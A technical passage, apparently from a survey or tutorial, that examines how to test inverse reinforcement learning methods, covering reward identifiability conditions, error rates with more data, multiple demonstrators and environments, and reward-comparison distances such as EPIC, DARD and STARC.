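Several later studies found that AIRL imitated or transferred poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, respond to these criticisms and propose a new condition for recovering a state-only reward:

$$\operatorname{rank}(P_\pi-I)=|S|-1 ,$$

where $P_\pi$ is the transition matrix averaged over the demonstrator's actions.

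This averaging discards the information the observer needs. If both actions in a two-state problem lead to state A or state B with equal probability, the condition holds, but the observer can't learn anything about the reward from the demonstrator's choices.

The condition can also fail when the reward is recoverable. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, the agent can never leave the first or third state, and from the middle state it moves to each of the three with probability 1/3. They conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward, which is correct if every action has the same random effect. But the same averaged matrix arises if the middle state has three actions, each leading to a different state, and the demonstrator uses them equally often. The matrix of differences between the actions' transition matrices, $D$, then has rank 2, and the policy determines the reward up to a constant.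 The condition on $D$ is the better one to use because it keeps the actions separate.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the averaged condition to dense random matrices. They prove that one singular value of $P_\pi-I$ is zero and the others approach 1 as the number of states grows, and they confirm this in simulations with 900 and 2,500 states. They take this as evidence that reward recovery is robust in large problems. But the identity matrix makes the singular values close to 1 even though the demonstrator has little influence. In a dense problem with 2,500 states, the expected next value varies between actions by only about 2% of the spread of values.

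Both papers also attribute poor transfer to the algorithm that trains the learner. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that an entropy bonus adds an unwanted term to the recovered reward, but the proof assumes the demonstrator has no such bonus. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, it follows the same rule as the learner and the extra term disappears. The advice to avoid the bonus therefore does not apply to the standard random test, though it may apply to robot-control tasks.

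econirl's *AIRL*, the documentation of a software package for estimating rewards, reports a more recent run with numerical scores. The run used 16 states, 4 actions, a state-only reward and 24,000 observations. After 150 rounds of training, the total variation distance between the recovered and true policies was 0.006, and the normalised reward error was about 0.10.

This test of reward recovery is easier than Fu and colleagues' in one respect, because the reward was a weighted sum of four known features, so the method had to find 4 weights instead of 16 separate rewards. The documentation also notes that the raw weights are not on the same scale as the true ones. This is a shortcoming if the temperature is known, because a soft-optimal policy then determines the scale.

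The developers also measured how much reward the learned policy would lose after changes to the environment, and found losses of 0.005 or less. But they kept that policy fixed instead of retraining it on the recovered reward. The losses therefore measure how well the existing policy performs after the change, and a method that copied the demonstrator without estimating any reward could score just as well.

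### How fast the error falls with more data

When the data determine the reward, more trajectories reduce the error at a predictable rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ features. Their method looks for the weights under which the demonstrator does least badly compared with the best possible policy, with both totals including the entropy bonus. In a deterministic problem whose true reward is one of the candidates, the expected squared error after $n$ trajectories approaches

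$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat\theta-\theta\big\|_H^2\approx\frac{\lambda d}{n},$$

where $\theta$ contains the true weights and $\hat\theta$ the estimated ones. The subscript $H$ means that the error is weighted by the curvature of the training loss, so an error counts for less in a direction where the loss is nearly flat.

The squared error therefore falls in proportion to $1/n$, so halving the error takes four times as many trajectories. Earlier results for this kind of method guaranteed only that the excess loss falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can do much better than $1/n$ in the deterministic case, even if it starts with a rough estimate of the weights.

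If the smallest curvature in any direction is 0.01, the ordinary squared error can be up to 100 times the weighted squared error. The $1/n$ rate does not apply to directions with no curvature.

With random transitions the rate is the same, but the constant can be larger. Fitting the demonstrator's action probabilities by maximum likelihood might give a smaller constant, but its loss can have several local minima where a search could get stuck. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both fast to compute and as accurate as the data allow.

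Their result assumes a fixed list of features. Belomestny and co-authors allow much more flexible policies and learn from one long trajectory, in which successive observations depend on one another. In their analysis, the rate depends on how smoothly the action values vary between states. When the transition probabilities are unknown, they separately bound the errors from estimating the policy, approximating the transitions and solving the equations. More demonstrations reduce the error in estimating the policy but cannot make up for a poor approximation of the transitions.

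van der Laan and colleagues provide confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, such as the value of a policy. This allows a further check in an artificial problem. The tester can draw many sets of trajectories from the same demonstrator and count how often the 95% intervals contain the true value. For quantities that differ between the rewards that fit, the true reward must also satisfy whatever normalisation the method assumes.

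### Finding out why a run failed

A tester can usually find the cause of a wrong reward by starting with the demonstrator's exact policy and adding sampling error only at the end. Adversarial methods normally need sampled transitions, but in a small problem the tester can calculate how often each transition occurs and weight the discriminator's loss by these frequencies.

1. **Check the problem and the objective.** Check the rank condition before the run. Then start the method at the true reward and value function, which only the tester knows. If it moves away, either its objective favours some other reward or the program contains a mistake. This would expose the error that comes from using a single sampled next state in AIRL.

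2. **Run the method from several starting points.** If the recovered reward does not reproduce the policy, a longer run or a smaller step size may help. A method restricted to state-only rewards can also fit badly because the true reward depends on the action.

3. **Compare the recovered rewards with one another.** Subtract each reward's mean first. If every run has a very low loss but the rewards still disagree, the likely cause is that the data do not determine the reward. For state-action rewards, the tester can confirm this by taking two runs with value functions $v_1$ and $v_2$ and setting $w=v_1-v_2$. The two rewards should then differ by $w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)w(s')$.

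4. **Look for hidden preferences if the runs agree on a wrong reward.** A penalty can make every run choose the same reward even though many others fit. The econirl version of AIRL, for example, has a small penalty on large parameters, which limits drift in directions that do not affect behaviour. The tester should vary or remove any such penalty, and check that the method has the right discount factor and temperature.

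5. **Replace the exact policy with trajectories.** Increase the amount of data fourfold several times, and draw several independent sets of trajectories at each size. An error that roughly halves each time is estimation error. An error that levels off well above zero has another cause, such as ambiguity or a wrong assumption.

The third step requires a lower loss for some problems than for others. An error of 0.0001 in the action probabilities changes the estimated value difference by about 0.001 in the original two-state problem. If each action reaches its intended destination only 50.5% of the time, the same error changes the difference by 0.08. The tester should therefore continue the search to a much lower loss before concluding that the data do not determine the reward, because disagreement that shrinks as the loss falls comes from an unfinished search.

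The two-state problem also shows what to expect in the last step. A state-only method's standard error for the value difference falls from about 0.1 with 1,700 observed choices to 0.05 with 6,800 and 0.025 with 27,200. If a method allows state-action rewards but fixes the reward for staying at zero, its estimate approaches the journey reward instead. Even after the tester removes the best-fitting constant, the estimate's root-mean-square error levels off at about 1.1 as the number of observed choices grows.

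Many methods also have settings that the tester must choose, such as the step size. Fu and colleagues chose theirs by grid search, trying many combinations. In a recovery test, the tester should pick the combination that best fits the demonstrations. Picking the one whose reward is closest to the true reward would use information that the tester is supposed to hide from the method, and nobody could do that with a real demonstrator.

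## Running the test with several demonstrators or environments

Inverse reinforcement learning that fails with one demonstrator can succeed when a second demonstrator with the same reward but a different policy is added. Cao and colleagues showed this on a random problem with ten states and five actions. With one demonstrator, whose discount factor was 0.95, all six runs ended in wrong rewards. When they added a second demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.25, the method recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six starting points.

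### Two discount factors

The new loss adds up the errors for both policies. Each demonstrator has its own value function, but the same reward must fit both policies. There are now 70 unknowns (50 rewards and 20 values) and 100 equations, one for each action probability of each demonstrator. With one demonstrator, there were 60 unknowns and 50 equations. If the rank condition holds, the loss is flat only in the direction that adds a constant to every reward.

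Cao and colleagues again took 2,000 steps with the Adam optimiser. The errors in the recovered reward were about ten times smaller than with one demonstrator, but the errors in the fitted action probabilities rose from about one part in ten thousand to about one in a thousand. Cao and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the optimiser. A tester who has both exact policies can avoid this error by solving the linear equations directly.

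A short calculation shows why it helps that the two discount factors are far apart. If both demonstrators act in the same environment, subtracting one demonstrator's equation from the other's removes the reward:

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi^1(a|s)}{\pi^2(a|s)}=\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,u(s')-d(s),\qquad u=\gamma_1v^1-\gamma_2v^2,\quad d=v^1-v^2 .$$

If $D$, the matrix of differences between the actions' transition matrices, has rank $|S|-1$, comparing this equation across actions gives $u$ up to a constant, and $d$ then follows. The first demonstrator's values are

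$$v^1=\frac{u-\gamma_2 d}{\gamma_1-\gamma_2}.$$

Any error in $u$ or $d$ is divided by the gap between the discount factors. Cao and colleagues use a gap of 0.7. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the gap would be 0.05 and the error would be roughly 14 times larger, so an observer working from trajectories would need about 200 times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

### Unknown discount factors

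Cao and colleagues gave the method the true discount factors. An observer of real people would rarely know them, and using the wrong ones can lead to a wrong reward that fits the observed behavior perfectly.

The two policies determine $u$ and $d$ whatever discount factors the observer assumes. Substituting any two different discount factors into the formula for $v^1$ therefore gives a reward that fits both policies exactly. So if the reward may depend on the action, the observer cannot infer the discount factors of two demonstrators in the same environment from their policies.

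Suppose the demonstrators in the two-state problem have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, so they head for B with probabilities 0.622 and 0.690. An observer who assumes the discount factors are 0.8 and 0.9 infers a reward of 3 for each step that begins in B, minus 1.9 for each step that heads for B. This reward reproduces both probabilities exactly at the assumed discount factors. But under this reward, an agent with a discount factor of 0.3 would head for B only 27% of the time, compared with 57% under the true reward.

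Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, using a toy domain with four states. From the first state, the agent can aim directly for a final state worth 10, or first for an intermediate state worth 6 or 7. The three actions succeed 95%, 90% and 60% of the time, and when an action fails, the agent stays where it is. An impatient agent goes straight for the final state, while a more patient one collects a smaller reward on the way.

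Yao and colleagues supplied the policies of two soft-optimal demonstrators and tried discount factors between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. For every pair of different values, exactly one reward (up to a constant) fitted both policies. They then trained agents with each reward in 100 new problems with different transition probabilities and discount factors. With about 40% of the rewards, the agents lost more than half of the achievable value on average. A unique fit therefore did not guarantee a reward that worked in new problems, because wrong pairs of discount factors also gave unique fits.

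The reward in this domain depends only on the state the agent reaches, which should make it easier to recover. But the agent has a real choice in only one of the four states, so its policy contains little information. In a random problem that passes the rank test for $D$ and has at least three states, two demonstrators are normally enough to determine both a state-only reward and their discount factors. A state-action reward normally requires a third demonstrator and at least four states.

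When Yao and colleagues added a third demonstrator, only the true discount factors fitted, in the toy domain and in two grid problems. This is encouraging, but a grid search can rule out only the values it tries, so another combination might fit between them.

Their practical algorithm was less accurate. It searches over discount factors and accepts a reward if it produces behaviour that matches the demonstrators' within a tolerance. In the toy domain it estimated discount factors of 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98, against true values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. The estimates were in the right order, but agents trained on the recovered reward lost an average of 21% of the achievable value in new problems. Yao and colleagues explain that, because of the tolerance, the algorithm accepts more rewards than the theory allows. An observer with a limited number of trajectories has to use some tolerance, so this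 result is probably closer to what happens in practice.

Dense random problems make the discount factors especially hard to estimate. Every action leads to nearly the same mixture of states, so the value functions of patient and impatient demonstrators have almost the same shape. A tester should therefore repeat the test with slightly wrong discount factors and see how much the recovered reward changes.

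### Two sets of transition probabilities

The second demonstrator can instead have the same discount factor but act under different transition probabilities. Paul Rolland and colleagues tested differences in discount factor and in transition probabilities in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Rolland and colleagues first drew 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions. The matrix for two demonstrators had the required rank of 35 every time, as expected for dense random matrices. This means the policies determined the reward in every problem, but it doesn't show that a method recovered the reward each time. The researchers show one recovered reward as an example.

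Their second test is more informative because its transitions have some structure. The agent can move up, down, left or right on a grid of 100 squares. With probability $1-\alpha$ it moves as intended, or stays put if the move would take it off the grid. With probability $\alpha$ it moves to a random neighbouring square. The reward depends on the action as well as the square. One demonstrator acted with $\alpha=0.4$ and the other with $\alpha=0.2$, both with a discount factor of 0.9. The rank condition held, and Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward up to a constant. They also succeeded when the demonstrators had the same $\alpha$ but different discount factors.

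Changing $\alpha$ works for much the same reason as changing the discount factor. The random part of a move is the same for every action, so a higher $\alpha$ gives the agent less influence over where it goes next. The immediate reward for an action stays the same, so future value counts for less in the choice. Working through the equations shows that any two different values of $\alpha$ below 1 are enough on this grid.

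The same thing happens in the two-state problem if each action reaches its intended destination only 75% of the time. Under the true reward, the demonstrator heads for B with probability 0.562 instead of 0.622, because aiming for B has become less effective. Under the journey reward, which is given for the trip to B, the probability rises to 0.679, so an observer who sees both environments can tell the two rewards apart.

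Different transition probabilities can also expose a wrong discount factor. If a tester independently draws two sets of transitions with five actions, and both demonstrators share one discount factor, the equations normally have no exact solution when the observer assumes the wrong value. This gives the observer a warning that two demonstrators in the same environment would not provide.

### Choosing environments for a demonstrator that always takes the best action

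An agent that always takes the best action reveals only which action is best, so observing it in two environments is rarely enough to recover its reward. Amin and Singh studied how much an experimenter can learn by observing such an agent in many environments.

They first consider an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its state or switch to the other one in the pair. The agent's choices show which state in each pair is better, and repeating this with the winners finds the best state. The same procedure with the losers finds the worst.

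In each of the remaining states, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. If the agent prefers the gamble, the experimenter raises $\alpha$ for that state in the next environment. If the agent prefers to stay, the experimenter lowers it. Each round halves the range in which the state's reward can lie. For 100 states, about 24 environments would be enough to find every reward to within a thousandth of the difference between the worst and best rewards.

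Nobody has that much control over a real environment, so Amin and Singh's experiments let the experimenter change the environment only with walls. The environment is a ten-by-ten grid, and the discount factor is 0.8. One randomly chosen square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the others have none. The experimenter has to find the six squares and work out that five of them are worth a tenth as much as the sixth.

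Walls can reveal that ratio because they change the distances to the rewards. Suppose the agent can settle on the square worth 10 or on one worth 1. It prefers the square worth 10 when that square is ten steps further away, because $10\times0.8^{10}=1.07$, but not when it is eleven steps further, because $10\times0.8^{11}=0.86$. Observing both choices shows that the larger reward is between 9.3 and 11.6 times the smaller one.

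Amin and Singh scored each method by its largest error on any square. To test learning from a single environment, they tried 100 random mazes, each with ten settings of Ng and Russell's penalty, and took the best result. Its error was still above 5, on a scale where the largest reward is 10. They needed the true reward to pick the best combination, so an experimenter with one maze and no knowledge of the true reward would normally do worse.

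They then compared random sequences of mazes with an adaptive method. After each observation, the adaptive method keeps every reward that is consistent with all the policies observed so far. It samples 1,000 of these rewards and ten candidate mazes, then picks the maze that would rule out the most rewards even if the agent behaved in the least informative way. Its error was 0.97 after 16 mazes and 0.27 after 25. The better of two random methods had an error of 0.97 after 25 mazes.

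An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the smaller rewards, so a method with that error could have missed one completely. An error of 0.27 is too small for that. The gain from choosing mazes adaptively therefore matters for the task, although most of the improvement over a single maze came from using many mazes.

Ng and Russell's sparsity penalty also helped all these methods somewhat, because the true reward is zero in 94 of the 100 squares. Smaller penalties gave similar results, but a setting of about 1 was so strong that the method began to return zero everywhere. This experiment doesn't show how well the adaptive method would work on a dense reward with no pattern.

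### Choosing environments for a soft-optimal demonstrator

Victor Villin and colleagues study the same choice for a soft-optimal demonstrator in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner is given the demonstrator's temperature and selects each round's transition probabilities from a fixed list.

The method starts by going through the list in order, to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeats these steps:

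1. For each set of transition probabilities, calculate how strongly the demonstrator's policy would respond to small changes in the estimated reward.
2. Compare this with the information from earlier rounds, and pick the transitions that would add most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.
3. Observe the demonstrator there and estimate the reward again from all the data.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the initial phase, the loss from training a policy on the recovered reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories. This holds for every set of transitions on the list, and the rate does not depend on the list's length. For transitions not on the list, part of the loss may never disappear, because it can depend on differences between rewards that no listed environment reveals.

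They tested the method on random problems with 20 states and five actions, with ten sets of transition probabilities to choose from and one trajectory per round. After 100 trajectories, they trained policies on the recovered reward under 1,000 new sets of transitions and recorded the worst loss. In one version of the test, all ten sets differed to a similar degree, while in the other, some were alike and some very different. The table gives the average worst loss over 20 runs, multiplied by 100.

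| How the learner collects and uses demonstrations | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after an initial phase | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One environment only | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

When the environments differed to a similar degree, nearly all the benefit came from using several of them, and the order hardly mattered. When the differences were uneven, actively choosing environments cut the loss by about a third compared with taking each in turn. It also beat an earlier method by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, which scored 16.5. In both versions, a reward learned from one environment did worse than copying the demonstrator, so someone with data from only one environment may gain nothing by estimating a reward with this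 kind of method.

The advantage was larger in a second test with 100 random mazes of 49 squares each. A learner that actively chose its mazes from the start did as well with 20 trajectories as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The active learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the demonstrator moves completely at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally good.

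Active choice did better without the initial phase in both tests, although the proof requires that phase. The required length depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the trajectories for the phase. They call this conservative and suggest that a better rule for when to switch could eliminate the difference in performance.

### When a second demonstrator with the same reward is realistic

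In an artificial test, the tester gives both demonstrators the same reward. Outside the test, a shared reward is most plausible when one agent acts under different conditions. Amin and Singh suggest asking a driver to cross several kinds of terrain, or watching a mouse in several mazes. Villin and colleagues point out that a robotics laboratory can easily change the weight or friction of an object, while every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Rolland and colleagues add that an observer may not have to intervene if the environment changes by itself, as it constantly does in finance.

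The agent must also have adapted to the change. If a driver drives on an icy road exactly as before, the two policies are identical and the log-probability reward fits both. When the rank condition holds, it is the only reward that fits both, up to a constant, so the observer would confidently conclude that the driver likes turning the wheel in a certain way.

Different discount factors are harder to find in one agent, so they usually require two people, who may also want different things. Yao and colleagues give the example of doctors who differ in how quickly they take intensive-care patients off a ventilator, and attribute the faster approach to a shorter planning horizon. But a doctor who waits longer may worry more that the patient will be unable to breathe unaided. The paper's other example, users of a health app who choose short-term or long-term goals, has the same weakness.

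Even a small difference between demonstrators' rewards can mislead an observer who assumes they share one. Suppose B is worth 1 to a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.5, and 1.2 to one with a discount factor of 0.8. The observer finds a shared reward that fits both policies exactly. It assigns 1.53 to each step that begins in B, which is more than B is worth to either demonstrator, and subtracts 0.27 for each step that heads to B.

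Larger problems provide more conditions for checking whether the demonstrators could share a reward. With ten states, five actions and two demonstrators, there are 50 equations and the required rank is 19, which leaves 31 independent conditions. With two actions instead of five, only one remains. If the best shared reward fits the observed policies worse than sampling error can explain, at least one assumption is wrong. The check does not show which one, and it cannot detect wrong discount factors when two demonstrators act in the same environment and the reward may depend on the action.

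## Scoring the recovered reward against the true one

The last step of the test compares the recovered reward with the hidden one. In the two-state problem, a method that sets $v=0$ returns the log-probability reward, which is −0.474 for heading to B and −0.974 for heading to A. This reward is perfect under some published scores and worse than a constant reward under others.

### Scores that compare behaviour

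The weakest scores compare policies in the training environment. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes one such score, the percentage of demonstrated state-action pairs on which the true and learned policies agree. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, a tester can compare action probabilities instead. A reward equal to the log of the demonstrator's action probabilities reproduces them exactly, so it gets a perfect score.

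Policy match counts every disagreement equally, whether the two actions are almost equally good or one of them is disastrous. Choi and Kim addressed this in 2011 with the inverse learning error, which measures how much value the learned policy loses. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ILE}=\big\|V(\pi^*_{R})-V(\pi^*_{\hat R})\big\|_1 .$$

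Here $\pi^*_R$ is the optimal policy for the true reward, $\pi^*_{\hat R}$ is the optimal policy for the recovered one, and $V$ lists the value of each state under the true reward. The error is the sum of the losses over all starting states.

In the two-state problem, a policy that maximises the log-probability reward always heads for B. It earns 1 from A and 2 from B, the most that any policy can earn, so the error is 0. The journey and reversed rewards also give an error of 0.

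Choi and Kim compared behaviour because very different rewards can lead to very similar policies, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) explains. That is a good reason if the goal is imitation, but it also means we cannot tell from the error whether a method found the true reward.

Some papers nevertheless treat it as a measure of the reward. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) describes it as inversely proportional to the accuracy of the learned reward. Snoswell and colleagues found that it fell as they added demonstrations in three standard problems with 10 to 500 states, and concluded that their algorithm recovered accurate rewards.

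One of their results shows why this doesn't follow. In a 16-state problem with slippery ice, even an optimal agent reaches the goal in only about 82% of attempts. The error fell to exactly zero only after they removed the failed attempts from the demonstrations. The remaining demonstrations overstated how often an optimal agent succeeds, but the learned reward still led to an optimal policy.

The size of the error is also hard to interpret. On the same problem, the new algorithm had an error of 55, and two older ones had errors of 634 and 597. These numbers rank the algorithms but don't show whether 55 is good, because the largest possible error depends on the problem. Dividing each error by that maximum would help. In the two-state problem the maximum is 2, which is the error of an agent that always heads for A.

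Ties between optimal policies can make the error arbitrary. If a method returns the same reward everywhere, every policy is optimal, and the error depends on which one the program picks. The soft-optimal policy for the recovered reward is unique, so using it avoids this problem.

### Comparing the two rewards directly

If theory says that the data determine the reward up to a constant, the natural score is the root-mean-square difference after subtracting each reward's mean:

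$$E=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|S||A|}\sum_{s,a}\Big[\big(\hat R(s,a)-\operatorname{mean}\hat R\big)-\big(R(s,a)-\operatorname{mean}R\big)\Big]^2}.$$

Dividing $E$ by the standard deviation of the true reward helps because a constant reward then scores exactly 1. In the two-state problem, $E$ is 0.56 for the log-probability reward and the standard deviation of the true reward is 0.5, so the score is 1.12, which is worse than the score for a reward of zero everywhere.

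Correlation leads to a similar conclusion. The log-probability reward averages −0.724 in both states, and the true reward depends only on the state, so their correlation over the four state-action pairs is exactly 0. The correlation with the true reward is −0.71 for the journey reward and −0.85 for the reversed reward.

Correlation stays the same when a reward is multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. This is appropriate when the temperature is unknown, because the data then don't determine the reward's scale. When the method is given the temperature, correlation can miss an error in scale. If the recovered reward in B is 10 and the true reward is 1, the correlation between the two rewards is still 1, even though the recovered reward makes a soft-optimal agent head for B much more often.

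*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) reports a high positive correlation between learned and true rewards on standard benchmarks, and offers it as grounds for using its imitation method for IRL. The method learns action values, calculates a reward from them, and adds a penalty on the reward, for example on its square. A strongly convex penalty of this kind leaves a single best solution. A high correlation may therefore arise partly because the true reward happens to resemble the one the penalty favours.

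Direct comparison can also be too strict. Suppose the journey reward is given for where the agent arrives, whichever action took it there. It then differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, so an agent trained on it behaves correctly under any transition probabilities. Yet the two rewards have a correlation of −0.71. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that ordinary distance can also be too lenient. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are very close, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

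### EPIC removes shaping before comparing

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which ignores shaping and does not require training a policy. It applies to rewards that may depend on the next state as well as on the state and action.

The first step removes any shaping. The tester chooses a distribution over states and one over actions, such as uniform ones, draws $S$, $S'$ and $A$ independently, and calculates

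$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ lowers every reward for leaving $s$, and therefore their average, by $\Phi(s)$. The formula subtracts that average, so $\Phi(s)$ cancels. $\Phi(s')$ cancels against the average reward for leaving $s'$. The last term removes the constant that remains.

The second step calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

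$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}=\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}.$$

A distance of 0 means the adjusted rewards agree up to scale on the transitions in that distribution, and 1 means they are opposites.

In the two-state problem, with uniform distributions, the adjusted true reward is 0.25 for a transition that ends in B and −0.25 for one that ends in A. The adjusted log-probability reward is 0.25 for moving from A or staying in B, and −0.25 for the other two choices. The two adjusted rewards are equal on all four possible transitions, so the distance between them is 0.

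If the tester instead draws the state, the action and the next state independently, half of the resulting transitions are impossible, such as staying in A and arriving in B. One adjusted reward then depends only on the next state and the other only on the state and action, so their correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.707.

EPIC comes with a guarantee. If a maximiser uses the recovered reward instead of the true one, Gleave and colleagues prove that it loses at most

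$$\frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} .$$

The number $K$ must be large enough that, for every transition, $K$ times its coverage probability is at least the probability that either reward's optimal policy makes that transition at any given step. The bound also holds in a new environment if the coverage distribution includes the transitions the agent would make there.

This proviso matters in the two-state problem. If the coverage distribution contains only the four possible transitions, it gives zero probability to the new transitions that occur when "stay" and "move" swap effects. No value of $K$ is then large enough, so the bound gives no guarantee for the swapped problem, even though the distance is 0. If the distribution covers all eight combinations equally, $K$ is 8 and the bound is above 100, although no policy can lose more than 1.

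Gleave and colleagues showed why coverage matters by designing a reward to make such scores misleading. In a maze, it equals the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. The distance between the two rewards was 0.00005 when the transitions came from an expert, who never goes near that spot, and 0.397 when they came from a mixture of expert and random behaviour. A policy trained on the designed reward scored −30.4, against −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

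In a small random MDP, a tester can list every transition and choose the coverage. Larger problems require sampling, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies how to compare rewards when the samples include few of the transitions.

### DARD and STARC use the transition probabilities

EPIC's first step evaluates the learned reward on impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. No training data resemble such a transition, so its learned reward is likely to be arbitrary.

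Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ is a possible next state from $s$ and $S''$ is one from $s'$. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC. Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD for physical environments whose transitions are unlikely to change much after training.

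In the two-state problem, DARD also gives a distance of 0 between the log-probability and true rewards if the program draws a separate random action for each step. Because the formula uses the same symbol $A$ throughout, a programmer could read it literally and use one random action in every term, which gives a distance of 0.23. A tester who reports DARD should therefore say how the program draws the actions.

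The last term can still include impossible transitions, because $S''$ follows from $s'$ and not from $S'$. Skalse and colleagues use this to construct a counterexample with three states in a fixed cycle and two rewards that are zero on every possible transition. All policies are therefore equally good under either reward, but the DARD distance between the two rewards is positive. They also note that nobody has proved a bound on the loss for DARD.

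They propose a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which take three steps:

1. Choose any fixed policy $\pi$, such as the uniformly random one, and calculate its value function $V^\pi$ under the reward. Replace the reward with
$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb E_{S'\sim T(\cdot|s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$
2. Divide the result by its length, for example the square root of the sum of its squares, unless it is zero everywhere.
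3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The first step computes the advantage of each action, which is how much better it is to take the action once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. In the two-state problem, a random policy has values of 0.5 and 1.5 under the true reward, so heading for B has an advantage of 0.25 and heading for A has −0.25. Under the log-probability reward, the random policy has a value of −1.448 in both states, but the advantages are the same, so the STARC distance is 0.

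Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove bounds in both directions. Suppose the recovered reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ then loses at most

$$U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,d$$

in true reward, where $J$ is a policy's expected total, $d$ is the distance, and $U$ does not depend on the rewards. For some pair of policies the loss is also at least a fixed fraction of the same quantity. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss in that environment.

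EPIC has neither guarantee. Its upper bound depends on the size of the reward's entries, and heavy shaping can make these enormous without changing the gap between the best and worst policies. It has no lower bound, and Gleave and colleagues explain that no distance could have one in every environment. For example, if actions never affect the next state, a policy optimized for one state-only reward loses nothing under another, even if the two rewards are very different.

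Skalse and colleagues also compared the distances on random MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards, they measured how well each distance correlated with the loss from optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance above. For one version of EPIC, replacing the sums of squares with the largest entry cut the correlation to 0.052.

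Estimating STARC distances from samples can distort them in larger problems. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was about 0.9 instead of 0, on a scale from 0 to 2. Skalse and colleagues think this happens because the calculation adds up absolute values, so noise always increases the result. A small MDP avoids this problem because the distance can be calculated exactly.

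All rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy rank policies in the same order in the training environment, so the guarantee means that STARC gives each of them a distance of 0 from the true reward there. STARC is therefore no better than policy match at detecting ambiguity in that environment. To detect it, the tester has to calculate the distance with different transition probabilities, which Skalse and colleagues recommend when the reward is meant for another environment.

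### Why the distances can disagree

In the two-state problem, the table's reward of −0.474 for moving from A could be for choosing "move" or for arriving in B. The demonstrator's behaviour is the same either way, because moving from A always leads to B. Any table of rewards for states and actions can be read in these two ways.

If the log-probability reward is given for arriving in a state, it differs from the true reward by shaping on all eight combinations of state, action and next state. The EPIC distance is then 0 for any coverage distribution, and an agent trained on the reward still prefers B after the actions swap effects. If the reward is given for taking an action, as in Cao and colleagues' theorem, the two rewards differ by shaping on only the four possible transitions.

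When transitions are random, the distances can disagree even in the training environment. Suppose each action reaches its intended destination 75% of the time. The log-probability reward for an action is the same wherever the agent ends up, whereas the shaping reward depends on the state it reaches. The two rewards have equal averages over the next state, and STARC compares these averages, so its distance is 0. EPIC and DARD compare individual transitions. On possible transitions, the correlation between the adjusted rewards is 0.5, so both distances are 0.5.

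A positive EPIC distance in a random MDP therefore doesn't prove that the recovered reward would lead to worse behaviour there. Even in the original two-state problem, the EPIC distance is 0 only because a random action is equally likely to lead to A or B. In a less symmetric problem, the EPIC and DARD distances can both be positive for a state-action reward that fits the policy exactly, even if transitions are deterministic.

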